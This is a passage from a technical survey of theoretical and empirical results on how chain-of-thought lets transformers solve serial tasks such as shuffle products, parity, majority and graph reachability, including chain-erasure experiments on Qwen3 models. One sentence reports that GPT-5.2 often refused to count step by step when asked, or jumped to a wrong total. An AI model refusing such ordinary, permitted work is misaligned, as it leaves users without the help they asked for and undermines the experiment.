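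This needs only constant precision, a weaker requirement than Merrill and Sabharwal's, and vectors whose length grows with log *n*, so that *n* positions can have different codes. However, each input length has its own weights. With log precision and vectors whose length may grow polynomially with *n*, *T* tokens can solve exactly those problems that a circuit with about *T* + 1 gates can solve when each gate may itself be any TC0 circuit. Each token adds one round of shallow parallel computation on everything written so far and records one symbol of the result.

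Feng and colleagues study chains that look like the working in a school exercise book. They replace ordinary numbers with the integers modulo a prime, where division also gives a whole number and every number can be a single token. Modulo 11, for example, the chain for (7 × 5 + 3) ÷ 4 is

(7 × 5 + 3) ÷ 4 = (2 + 3) ÷ 4 = 5 ÷ 4 = 4,

because 35 leaves 2 and 4 × 4 leaves 5. Every line does one operation and copies the rest. A transformer with five layers, five heads per layer and vectors of a fixed size can write such chains for expressions of any given maximum length. Four layers are enough to solve systems of linear equations by eliminating one unknown at a time. The model uses ordinary softmax attention, and log precision suffices. But the weights depend on the maximum length and may grow with it, and copying makes the chains long, with order *n*² tokens for *n* operations.

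Feng and colleagues' most general result covers dynamic programming, a method that breaks a problem into many small ones and solves each using earlier answers. One example is edit distance, the smallest total penalty for the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. The method fills in a table with one entry for each pair of beginnings of the two strings, and each entry depends on three neighbouring entries and two characters. Two strings of 20 characters give 441 entries, which the chain of thought lists in order. Feng and colleagues prove that a transformer of constant size can write such a chain whenever the table has polynomially many entries, each entry depends on a fixed number of input tokens and earlier entries, and a small network can compute the rules that connect them. They also let the model feed back a whole vector containing an entry's index and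 value, whereas a real model would have to choose tokens from a vocabulary.

They then trained transformers of this kind from scratch on a million examples per task. Three-layer models trained on worked solutions were almost always right, even on systems of five equations, where a correct chain is roughly 500 tokens long. Models trained to answer directly, including deeper ones, mostly stayed below 60% accuracy.

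### How short a chain can be

The constructions so far show what chain length is enough, but not whether a shorter chain would work. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain lengths for models in which every attention head attends to a single position.

They prove that if a chain whose length grows more slowly than *n* suffices for a task in such a model, then fixing suitable values in a small share of the input, say 10% of the positions, can settle the answer whatever the other 90% contain. For example, a single 0 settles the AND of *n* bits, and a single head that looks for a 0 can compute it with no chain. Parity needs order *n* written tokens because flipping any bit that is still free flips the answer. A chain of running parities achieves that length.

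This needs proof because a head that looks at only one position can still choose that position based on all *n* bits, as it does for AND. The proof fixes some of the bits so that they always draw the heads' attention. Every vector in the network, and so every written token, then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is short, fixing those few bits for each token in turn determines the whole chain and the answer, while leaving most of the input free.

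The same theorem gives order *n* tokens for the middle digit of the product of two *n*-digit binary numbers and for the median of *n* numbers. A method based on the Fourier transform computes the full product in at most order *n* log *n* tokens, compared with order *n*² for long multiplication. For the median, the chain that lists the smaller half of the numbers is as short as possible up to a constant factor. Deciding whether one node leads to another in a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops, takes order *E* log *V* tokens for *E* edges and *V* nodes. That is also linear in the length of the input, because the prompt has to list every edge and naming a node takes about log *V* binary digits.

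These bounds do not depend on any conjecture, and they hold even if the weights differ for each input length. The content of the chain also matters, since polynomially many filler tokens do not help with parity in this model. But the bounds concern the worst input of each length, and they depend heavily on the type of attention. Parity, multiplication and the median all lie in TC0, and a log-precision model that can average over positions computes parity in two layers without writing any steps. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether other formal models allow much shorter chains that training could also find.

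In this model, a single pass with one-position attention is enough for any regular language in AC0, while every other regular language needs a chain of order *n* tokens. Counting modulo 3 is outside AC0, so the division example does need its chain in this model.

Their experiments suggest that trained softmax models also can't shorten the chain much. They trained transformers on parity with up to 500 bits and let the chain contain only every *k*-th running parity. This worked for *k* up to about 3. For the median, skipping even every other number sometimes led to failure.

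### Bandwidth instead of depth

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different bottleneck, the amount of information that can move through the model while it produces one token. In its bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) model, the text can be cut at any point into two parts, and only two things pass from the first part to the second. One is a summary of the first part, *a* bits long, which the model prepares without seeing the second part. The other is a set of at most *b* tokens from the first part, which the second part selects by attention. The paper calls *a* the prefix bandwidth and *b* the attention bandwidth. The model must give the right answer wherever the cut falls, and a task is easy if some constant *a* and *b* are enough for all input lengths.

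The computation on either side of the cut is unlimited, so the tasks that are hard for a BAPO differ from those that are hard for shallow circuits. Parity is easy because one bit can summarize the first part. Every regular language is also easy because the summary only has to contain the automaton's state. This includes the shuffles of five cards, which TC0 probably can't compute. Majority is hard because the summary would have to contain a count, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, though shallow threshold circuits can compute it easily.

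Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a BAPO with constant bandwidth needs at least order *n* written tokens for majority and for triplet matching, which asks whether a list contains two numbers that sum with its last number to zero modulo *m*. For reachability in a directed graph with *E* edges, it needs at least order *E* tokens. The proof constructs a large set of inputs in which the model always attends to the same decoy tokens. If the first part of the input can take more than 2ᵃ values, two of them must have the same *a*-bit summary. The model then receives identical information in both cases at every step, so it writes the same chain and the same answer. The second part can be chosen so that the correct answers differ, which means the model gets one of the two inputs wrong.

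The table compares how many written tokens some tasks need in the worst case under each set of assumptions. The entries for division and for majority with one-position attention follow from the general theorems.

| Task | Averaging attention, log precision | Attention to one position | BAPO, constant bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity of *n* bits | none | order *n* | none |
| Remainder on division by 3 | none | order *n* | none |
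| Majority of *n* bits | none | order *n* | at least order *n* |
| Reachability, *E* edges and *V* nodes | more than order log *n*, if standard conjectures hold | order *E* log *V* | at least order *E* |

Some hard tasks don't need a chain of thought that grows linearly with the input, even for a BAPO. Following pointers through a list, where each entry gives the position of the next, takes only one token per hop, and there can be far fewer hops than entries.

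If the chain copies the input, one side of any cut contains a complete copy, and unlimited computation lets that side solve any problem, including undecidable ones. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore base their estimates of sufficient length on a stricter version, in which a BAPO must also be able to compute the summary. In that version, majority takes at most order *n* log *n* tokens, triplet matching at most order *n*, and reachability at most order *V*².

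They compared this with the behavior of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. Input sizes ranged from 5 to 101, with 500 test cases per size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 soon fell to chance on all three tasks as inputs grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and its number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplet matching at size 101, but its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75%. On tasks that are easy for a BAPO, the models used far fewer tokens, and the number often didn't grow with input size.

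A model that uses a linear number of tokens may not need that many. Limiting the length is a better test, so Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and asked for a visible chain of a fixed number of words. On inputs of size 101, chains of 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the accuracy on triplet matching and reachability, while chains of 200 words, about two per item, gave nearly perfect accuracy. The test failed on majority because GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped straight to a wrong total.

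The theorem does not explain these failures. Among 101 bits there are at most 101 ones, and seven bits are enough to store the count, so a BAPO with a prefix bandwidth of seven can solve majority at this size without a chain. A real model's vectors have room for far more than seven bits, so the linear bound applies to GPT-5.2 at such lengths only if its trained weights achieve a tiny bandwidth compared with the size of its vectors. The results fit that idea, but they would also fit a model that has the capacity to count in one pass but never learned to.

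### Longer inputs and harder problems

A model that writes correct chains in training may not do so for longer inputs. Of the constructions above, only Merrill and Sabharwal's uses one set of weights for every length, and even there the numbers need more bits as the text grows. Li and colleagues and Feng and colleagues choose new weights for each length or maximum length. In the division example, a model trained on numbers of up to 500 digits could learn the six-row table perfectly and still fail to find digit 501, if it locates digits through position vectors that were not trained. In a small test of longer inputs, Feng and colleagues trained a three-layer model on expressions with 1 to 15 operations, and it still did well on 16 to 18. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence about inputs ten times as long. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions do not imply that a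 transformer can learn to use its steps effectively.

Even a model that always kept track of its position in a chain would be limited by the number of tokens it can generate. Tomlinson and colleagues use a classical theorem about running times to show that, for any power of *n*, some problems in P need chains that grow at least that fast. No chain of polynomial length is enough for problems outside P, which provably include deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an *n* × *n* board. The same holds for NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, unless P equals NP, which few theorists expect. Small instances can still be solved. For example, a long enough chain could list all 181,440 possible round trips through ten cities.

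## Which tasks are proved to need written steps, and on what assumptions

Proving that a task needs written steps means showing that no single forward pass can do it. At log precision, every forward pass is in TC0, so it would be enough to prove that some problem outside TC0 can be solved by a transformer with written steps. Nobody has proved that such a problem exists. The permanent is outside TC0 if a simple procedure has to generate the circuits, but a transformer probably can't compute it with polynomially many written steps either, so it doesn't show that written steps help.

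Most impossibility claims for log-precision models therefore depend on the unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

### Even shuffles of five objects

The standard test case is a narrower version of the card task that allows only even shuffles. A shuffle is even if an even number of swaps can produce it, and 60 of the 120 shuffles of five cards are even. These 60 form a group called A5. The word problem for A5 is to find the combined effect of a list of *n* even shuffles, and it lies outside TC0 if and only if TC0 and NC1 differ.

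If the problem is outside TC0, then TC0 and NC1 differ, because combining neighbouring shuffles in a tree solves the problem in NC1. The converse follows from a theorem Barrington proved in the 1980s, which shows how to turn any NC1 circuit into a list of even shuffles. Each gate becomes a stretch of the list that has the combined effect of one particular shuffle if the gate outputs 1 and leaves the cards in place if it outputs 0.

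For an AND gate, suppose the stretch for one input produces a shuffle *α* if that input is 1 and no change if it is 0, and the stretch for the other input does the same with a shuffle *β*. Barrington's list does the first stretch, then the second, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. If either input is 0, its two stretches do nothing and the other two cancel. If both are 1, the four need not cancel, because the order of shuffles matters. For example, let *α* move the card in place 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and let *β* move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Together, the four stretches move 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. This is a single loop through all five places, like *α* and *β*, so after a fixed relabelling of the places it can stand for a 1 at the next gate. A NOT gate only needs a fixed adjustment to its input's stretch.

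Each level of AND gates makes the list four times as long. A circuit of depth 5 gives at most 1,024 shuffles, and a circuit of depth log₂ *n* gives at most *n*², which is polynomial. Each shuffle depends on only one input bit. A constant-depth circuit for products in A5 could therefore be used to solve every problem in NC1 at constant depth.

The construction works only if this pattern of doing and undoing never cancels out, however deeply the gates are nested. If the order of operations doesn't matter, as with turns of a clock hand, the four stretches always cancel. In groups called solvable, the nested pattern cancels after a fixed number of levels. Barrington and Thérien showed in 1988 that the word problems of solvable groups lie in TC0. The shuffles of four objects form a solvable group, so the test case needs five objects.

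A transformer that writes a chain of thought can do the task by writing the running product after each shuffle. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that gradient descent can find such weights even for a one-layer model. But if the task is to follow one object through a list of shuffles, the trained model handles only lists a constant factor longer than those in training.

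### Paths through graphs, and circuits as inputs

A list of shuffles can also be drawn as a graph. The first column has five nodes, one for each place, and each shuffle adds another column of five. Edges link each place to the place where the next shuffle sends its card. This gives five separate paths, each ending at its card's final place, so any shallow circuit for reachability would also give a shallow circuit for the word problem.

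*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses a series of reductions from the problem of composing shuffles of five objects to show that a simple graph task is hard. Given a graph made of two chains of equal length, the model must name the end of the chain that contains a given node. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no constant-depth transformer can do this on long inputs without written steps. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) makes a similar argument about questions such as "who is the teacher of the neighbour of Ana's boss?" With only five people and relations that permute them, questions with *k* such hops include the A5 word problem.

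Reachability in undirected graphs is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory, so Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable with that much memory. For directed graphs, the corresponding conjecture is that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory by a nondeterministic machine, which may guess its next move. Evaluating a circuit is among the hardest problems in P, so a proof that it needs written steps only has to assume that TC0 and P differ.

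These assumptions can be ordered by strength. NC1 lies inside the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, which lies inside its nondeterministic version, which lies inside P. If TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from all the larger classes, but the reverse does not follow. Even if someone found a constant-depth method for A5 products, circuit evaluation might still need written steps. The case that the word problem needs written steps is therefore the most vulnerable of the four, although theorists can say the most about it.

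### Proofs that need no conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) explains why the conjecture is hard to remove. The best proved lower bounds for TC0 circuits show that, for some problems, a circuit of depth *d* needs at least *n* to the power 1 + *ε* wires, where *ε* shrinks exponentially as *d* grows. An attention layer compares all pairs of positions, so simulating one takes at least about *n*² wires. The known bounds therefore don't rule out that a single layer could solve such a problem. Even raising the exponent to 1 + 1/*d* would be a breakthrough in complexity theory.

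Unconditional results avoid unproven assumptions by restricting the transformer. A transformer with constant precision cannot compute parity in one pass on long inputs. Amiri and colleagues prove minimum chain lengths for transformers whose attention heads each attend to a single position. Other results limit the number of layers and the size of the vectors.

For a single layer, the argument only needs to count bits. Suppose a prompt lists the home towns of *n* people and the mayors of *n* towns, then asks for the mayor of Ana's home town. The last position has to fetch the town and the mayor in the same step. Without knowing the town, it would need the whole table of mayors, which is about *n* log *n* bits. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a layer with *H* heads, vectors of *d* entries and *p* bits per entry must get some such question wrong if *H*(*d*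 + 1)*p* is less than *n* log *n*. With 64 heads, 4,096 entries and 16 bits, the inequality holds only when the tables have more than about 235,000 rows. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) lists a similar bound by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky for finding an earlier occurrence of a token and copying what followed it, where the product of head count, dimension and precision must grow in proportion to *n*.

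Chen and colleagues were the first to prove an unconditional bound for transformers with several layers. Each lookup in their task uses a new piece of information. To continue the example, the prompt lists the mayor of every town in every year, then everyone's home town, then a person, then a year. The task is to name the mayor of that person's home town in that year.

Suppose a question names a person and then a year, and asks who was mayor of that person's town in that year. A model with three layers can answer without written steps. In the first layer, the person's token retrieves the town. In the second, the year's token copies the town from the person's token. In the third, the year's token looks up the mayor. This plan fails with two layers. The person's token can't look up the mayor because the year comes later in the text, and the year's token receives the town only in the second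 layer, which leaves no layer for the lookup. The year's token could instead collect all the mayors for that year in the first layer, but small vectors can't hold them all.

To rule out every other plan, Chen and colleagues treat each layer as a round of messages between people standing in a line, each holding one part of the prompt. Nobody remembers anything about the parts after their own. The proof constructs, layer by layer, a large set of versions of the biggest table that all produce the same messages to everyone later in the line. After the last layer, the final person has received identical messages for versions with different correct answers, so they must get at least one wrong.

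In general, a model with *L* layers cannot do *L* such lookups in a row if the product of its number of heads, head size and bits per entry is at most *n* to the power 1/16*ᴸ*. A model with *L* + 1 layers can do them with vectors that barely grow with *n*, and so can a one-layer model that writes *L* steps. This proves, without relying on any conjecture, that written steps make some tasks easier.

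The theorem applies only under narrow conditions. Each number of layers *L* has its own task, and one more layer removes the need for written steps. The proof also relies on the tables coming in a fixed order and on tokens being unable to attend to later ones. Models whose tokens attend in both directions need only order log *L* layers for the same task. The size condition is by far the biggest restriction. For two layers, the number of heads times the entries per head times the bits per entry can be at most the prompt length to the power 1/256. A model with 64 heads of 64 entries each and 16 bits per entry has a product of 2¹⁶, so the theorem applies to it only when the prompt has at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens.

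It also leaves open the case of plain *k*-hop questions, which lack the extra information at each hop. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* notes that proving an unconditional bound for them seems to require restricting the attention patterns.

Mirtaheri and colleagues replace the circuit conjecture with an assumption about how models search graphs. In their abstraction, each step of a chain can query the neighbours of only one node. On a graph of two separate paths of length *L*, starting from the end of one path, *L* − 1 queries are always enough to find which of two endpoints is on the same path. With at most (*L* − 2)/2 queries, the accuracy is exactly one half. However, a real forward pass can follow more than one link, and they present the abstraction as a simplification with only heuristic support.

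| Task | Single passes that fail on long inputs | Unproved assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of *n* even shuffles of five objects | any fixed depth, log precision | TC0 differs from NC1 |
| Reachability in undirected graphs | any fixed depth, log precision | TC0 lacks some problem solvable with logarithmic memory |
| Evaluating a given circuit | any fixed depth, log precision | TC0 differs from P |
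| Parity | any fixed depth, constant precision | none |
| One lookup that depends on another | one layer of limited size | none |
| *L* lookups in a row, each with new information | *L* layers of very limited size, no looking ahead | none |

### Wrong on some input, or on most

If a problem lies outside TC0, every TC0 circuit family gets some input wrong at infinitely many lengths, but it may get only one wrong at each of those lengths. Similarly, the result by Mirtaheri and colleagues about voting over short chains shows that the vote can't be right on every graph, but it doesn't rule out a model that is right on nearly all of them.

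An example from He and colleagues uses A5. Suppose that lists with more than three shuffles that move any cards have a total probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. A shallow circuit can count these shuffles up to each position, pick out the first, second and third, and look up their product in a table with 60³ = 216,000 rows. It gives the right answer on every other list, so its accuracy is at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. But the word problem itself still lies outside TC0 if the conjecture holds.

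For lists of random shuffles, no such escape is possible. The proof disguises a hard list as a random one. Take three shuffles *g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃, and pick four even shuffles *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ at random. Writing *h*⁻¹ for the shuffle that undoes *h*, the disguised list is

*h*₀⁻¹*g*₁*h*₁,  *h*₁⁻¹*g*₂*h*₂,  *h*₂⁻¹*g*₃*h*₃.

In the product of the disguised list, *h*₁ cancels with *h*₁⁻¹ and *h*₂ with *h*₂⁻¹, leaving *h*₀⁻¹(*g*₁*g*₂*g*₃)*h*₃. Multiplying by *h*₀ on the left and *h*₃⁻¹ on the right recovers the product of the original list. The disguised list is also uniformly random, whatever the original was, because *h*₁ randomizes its first entry, *h*₂ its second and *h*₃ its third.

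If a shallow circuit were right on 99% of random lists, we could use it to build one that is right on every list. To solve a particular list, we would disguise it in many random ways, run a copy of the circuit on each version in parallel, undo the disguises and take the most common answer. This adds only a constant amount of depth. With enough versions, some single choice of the random disguises works for every list of that length, so we can build that choice into the circuit. The conjecture rules out a shallow circuit that is always right, so for long enough lists, the circuit with 99% accuracy can't exist either.

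The argument extends to circuits that are only slightly more accurate than a random guess, which is right 1/60 of the time. Voting no longer works at that level, because a circuit with 2% accuracy might favour one particular wrong answer. He and colleagues instead use the fact that, once the disguise is removed, the circuit's errors follow the same pattern for every list. The larger circuit can store that pattern as 60 frequencies, try each of the 60 possible answers, and choose the one that best fits the frequencies it observes. Two answers could fit equally well only if the pattern barely changed when shifted from one to the other. In A5, that would make all 60 frequencies nearly equal, which would mean the circuit was only guessing. He and colleagues credit the underlying hardness result to Miles and Viola, who proved it in 2013.

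The last step fails for the full set of 120 shuffles. A shallow circuit can count the odd shuffles in the list to find whether the product is odd or even, then guess among the 60 shuffles of that parity, which makes it right 1/60 of the time instead of 1/120. A5 has no similar partial answer that a shallow circuit could use to improve its guess.

The usual conjecture implies only that shallow circuits fail at infinitely many lengths, perhaps with exceptions in between. These statements require the circuits to fail at every sufficiently large length, so He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger version of the conjecture.

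### The ceiling of a task

*Ceiling of a Task* (He and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to use these results to predict what trained models can do without their chains of thought. The ceiling is the best accuracy that any circuit of depth at most *d* and size at most *nˢ* can reach on inputs drawn from a given distribution. Without the limits on depth and size, a lookup table would bring every ceiling to 1.

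Li and colleagues call a task inherently serial if no shallow circuit family solves every input. It is average-case serial if the best accuracy such circuits can reach stays below 1 by some fixed margin once inputs are long enough, and maximally serial if that accuracy falls to the level of guessing. They illustrate the difference with groups that include Z60, the 60 positions of a clock hand, and A4 × Z5, which combines the even shuffles of four objects with a five-step clock.

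| Word problem, random lists | Random guess | Ceiling for long lists | Degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z60 | 1/60 | 1 | not serial |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | not serial |
| All shuffles of five objects | 1/120 | 1/60 | average-case serial |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | maximally serial |

The ceilings of the last two rows depend on the conjecture.

Three theorems follow, and all rely on the fact that a constant number of forward passes is still a shallow circuit. The Necessity theorem covers an experiment in which a model writes its chain, the experimenter replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question, and the model then answers. The answer has the same distribution as if the model had never written the chain, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

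The Depth theorem limits how closely a shallow procedure can imitate a model's chains. Suppose a model is right on 95% of long A5 lists, and a shallow procedure tries to write similar chains directly from the question. For some set of chains, the probabilities assigned by the model and the imitator must differ by at least about 0.93. Otherwise, the model could answer from the imitated chains and exceed the accuracy ceiling for shallow procedures. The theorem also covers systems that draft a whole text in parallel and revise it a fixed number of times. It shows that the number of rounds must grow with the input, but not how fast. He et al. conjecture that A5 needs a chain of at least order *n*/log *n* tokens.

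According to the Locality theorem, a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does. This follows almost immediately, because the model produces the answer from them in one pass.

The Necessity and Depth theorems rule nothing out on a task whose ceiling is 1. They are informative only where the ceiling is known to be low, which so far means a few artificial tasks like A5. The ceiling and the list length at which it drops both depend on *d* and *s*, so the bound may not affect a deeper or wider model until the lists are much longer. The theorems don't give that length for any model. For lists of length four, a lookup table with 60⁴ (about 13 million) rows already solves A5.

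### Small models with and without their chains

To test the predictions, He and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4 and 8 layers from scratch on random lists of elements from the four groups. One set of models learned to write every running product before answering. On A5, these models reached 1.000 accuracy at every length up to 128. When the running products were replaced with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 0.0167 expected from guessing among A5's 60 elements.

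Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer did not change this. After it, models only partly trained on chains of length 32 reached an accuracy of 0.709 to 0.804 with their chains and 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

The erasure results on A5, including the match with 1/60, agree with the Necessity theorem, but they would look the same if the theorem were false. Accuracy fell to guessing on every other group too, including Z60 and A4 × Z5, where shallow circuits can be perfect. On parity, the chain-trained models fell to about 0.5 when they lost their chains, although models trained to answer without a chain solved the task in 15 of 18 runs. A model that has learned to copy its answer from the end of its chain has nothing to copy once the chain is gone, whether or not the task is serial.

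The models trained without chains are more informative. Their training targets included the correct running product at every position, which gave them a strong signal to learn from. On A5, accuracy collapsed at length 16 with two layers and at length 64 with four layers, while eight layers still reached 0.886 at length 64.

He and colleagues also measured how far into the list a model tracks the product, defined as the longest prefix in which accuracy is at least 0.9 at every position. This prefix was about 8 items for two layers, 30 for four and 110 for eight, and for the smaller models it stayed the same as the lists grew longer. Doubling the layers therefore made it nearly four times as long. A model that handled one item per layer would only double it, so these networks must combine several items in each layer, as tree-shaped solutions do. Each model has a limit that grows with depth,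 as one would expect if products in A5 need depth. But the specific lengths come from training runs, and the theorem doesn't predict them.

At length 128, the models without written steps got right only what can be computed by counting. They were correct on Z60 and right a quarter of the time on A4 × Z5. On A4 × Z5, they had worked out the part of the product that doesn't depend on order and were guessing among the four remaining possibilities, even though a shallow circuit can compute the rest. On all 120 shuffles of five objects, every run at this length learned whether the product was odd or even and scored about 1/60. At lengths from 16 to 64, some runs didn't learn this and scored about 1/120.

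Models trained only on the final answer learned nothing on any of the four groups, not even on Z60 with eight items. Low accuracy without a chain of thought can therefore come from the training signal as easily as from a limit on what the transformer can express.

He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write only every *k*-th running product, so a list of *n* items gave a chain of *n*/*k* steps. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for every chain shorter than *n*, even at *n*/2 steps, where each step only has to combine two new items with the previous product. They take this as evidence that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input, but *n*/2 also grows with the input. Depth can't explain the failure either, because a four-layer model with denser supervision can follow about 30 items in one pass. The most likely cause is again training.

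### Qwen3 on the same problem in words

He and colleagues then gave the A5 problem to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, part of a family of open models from 2025. The prompt described an object with 60 named orientations and gave a starting orientation, a list of rotations, and a table showing where each rotation leads from every orientation. The models had to name the final orientation and could write up to 2,048 tokens first. Each model saw 200 lists at each length from 4 to 16.

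| Qwen3-32B, accuracy with its chain / with filler instead | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A5 (ceiling 1/60) | 0.62 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| Z60 (ceiling 1) | 0.60 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| A4 × Z5 (ceiling 1) | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.03 |

Without their chains, all four models scored near the level of guessing on A5 at every length. They did just as badly on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the theory allows perfect accuracy, so seriality cannot be the reason, although the A5 result alone again agrees with the theory. Seriality also doesn't explain the failure on four rotations, which need only two rounds of pairwise combination, few enough for a network with dozens of layers.

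He and colleagues report that they wrongly expected little or no loss on the solvable groups. They conclude that the models step through the list for all three groups and don't use the shortcut that two of the groups allow. They add that the theorems give only an upper bound on accuracy after erasure and don't predict how far accuracy falls when that bound is 1.

Accuracy with the chain also fell quickly as the number of rotations grew, from 0.62 at four to 0.075 at twelve for the largest model. He and colleagues link this to the Depth theorem, but that theorem concerns imitators and doesn't predict how often a model makes mistakes in its own chain. A limit of 2,048 tokens leaves about 170 tokens for each of twelve rotations, though one token per rotation would be enough in principle. Either the models ran out of room because they wrote a great deal per step, or they looked up the wrong entries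 in a large table, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

In the same experiment, the models also did a simpler task, counting marked items in a text, which shallow circuits can do at any length. When filler replaced its chain, Qwen3-32B lost 0.02 at the shortest length and 0.80 at the longest. Erasing the chain can therefore cause a large loss even on a task whose ceiling is 1.

### Mathematics benchmarks

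The last experiments used real problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style questions, and AIME, a harder American school competition. He and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and three models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME problems and 69 on the 2025 ones. Without the chain, the models still answered 13% to 33% of the MATH-500 questions correctly, and the largest model answered the most.

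Other edits kept part of each chain. Qwen3-32B solved 13.3%, 33.3% and 60.0% of the 2024 AIME problems when it kept the first 25%, 50% and 75% of its chain. The kept part already contained the correct answer 15.8%, 38.3% and 68.3% of the time. Accuracy closely followed how often the answer had already appeared, so cutting a chain short mostly seems to test whether the model can find an answer it has written.

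Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045, while shuffling all the tokens lowered it to the level of an empty chain. He et al. attribute the second result to serial work that a single pass can't do. But shuffling also removes the order of the tokens, which no amount of computation can reliably restore. In their appendix, they construct two models that write identical chains and always answer correctly. When the chains are shuffled, one model stays accurate and the other falls to chance. A drop after shuffling therefore depends on how the model reads its chain and need not reflect the chain itself.

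The same pattern of losses appeared in 19 versions of Qwen3 that the researchers trained further with reinforcement learning, some with a reward for correct answers and some with a random reward. They excluded three more versions whose final answers did not depend on the chain at all.

These losses show that the models relied heavily on their chains. They don't show that every model of that size must, because nobody knows the highest accuracy such a model could reach on MATH-500 or AIME without a chain. It isn't even clear how to define that limit for a fixed set of 500 questions, since a shallow circuit can answer them all from a 500-row table. The theorems concern families of problems that grow without limit, so applying them would require sorting the benchmark problems into such families and showing that a particular family is hard for shallow circuits on typical inputs. He and colleagues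 call the accuracy that remains the part of the benchmark that a model solves without serial computation. That is a fair description of the model tested, but a better-trained model of the same depth might answer some of the other questions without a chain.

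## Real input lengths and the shortcuts models learn

The bounds on a single forward pass apply as inputs grow without limit, so by themselves they rule out nothing at any fixed length. A task with finitely many inputs can always be solved by a lookup table, which has constant depth. Multiplying four even shuffles of five objects takes a table with 13 million rows, while multiplying 1,024 of them would take 60¹⁰²⁴ rows, a number with 1,821 digits. A deeper circuit can be smaller, because it can combine several neighbouring shuffles at a time and look up each product in a smaller table.

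| Shuffles combined at once | Rounds for 1,024 shuffles | Rows in each lookup table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 5 | about 13 million |
| 32 | 2 | about 8 × 10⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 1 | about 7 × 10¹⁸²⁰ |

If the number of rounds stays at five while the list grows, the tables get much larger. At 1,024 shuffles, each table has about *n* to the power 2.4 rows. At a million, each round must combine sixteen shuffles at a time, and the exponent is 4.7. At a trillion, it is about 38. TC0 allows any fixed exponent, so this method falls outside the class only because the exponent keeps rising. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the size of every fixed-depth method for this task eventually outgrows any fixed power of *n*, but the conjecture doesn't imply a specific length at which this happens.

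Real inputs have a maximum length. Kolaitis and Sengupta call unbounded input a useful abstraction and note that a deployed model has a fixed context window, for example 256,000 tokens. Combining 256,000 items pairwise in a tree takes 18 rounds.

### What the number of rounds leaves out

Ten rounds for 1,024 items, or 20 for a million, is fewer than the number of layers in real models, which is around 32 in the smaller open ones and perhaps 100 in the best closed ones. But this comparison overstates how much room a single pass has, because it ignores several other computational requirements.

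The number of layers a model needs depends partly on how many layers each round of combining shuffles takes, which is at best one. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes a scheme that takes one layer per round. In the first layer, every position combines its own shuffle with the one before it. In later layers, it combines its result with the result two positions back, then four, then eight. After *l* layers each position holds the product of the last 2*ˡ* shuffles, so ten layers cover 1,024. A model needs extra layers if one layer can't both find the right earlier position and do the combining, or if the model must first work out which shuffle a sentence describes.

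A tree also has to store more at each position. When it combines the middle of a list, the state at the start of that stretch isn't available yet, so it has to record where every possible starting state would lead. In the division-by-3 example, reading the digits 1 and 0 turns remainder 0 into 2, 1 into 0 and 2 into 1. Reading 1 and 1 leaves every remainder unchanged. So the four digits 1011 have the same effect as 10, and the final 0 of 10110 doubles the remainder, modulo 3. Starting from 0, we get 2 and then 1, the remainder of 22. The tree works here because three entries describe the effect of any stretch of digits, however long.

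In general, the description needs one entry per state. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can simulate every finite automaton in this way. The number of layers grows in proportion to log *n*, the vector length to the number of states, and the feed-forward width to the square of the number of states. For three states, that width is tiny. But a program with ten variables that each take ten values has 10¹⁰ states, so the width would be on the order of 10²⁰. No model could be that wide, even though the method needs only ten or twenty rounds.

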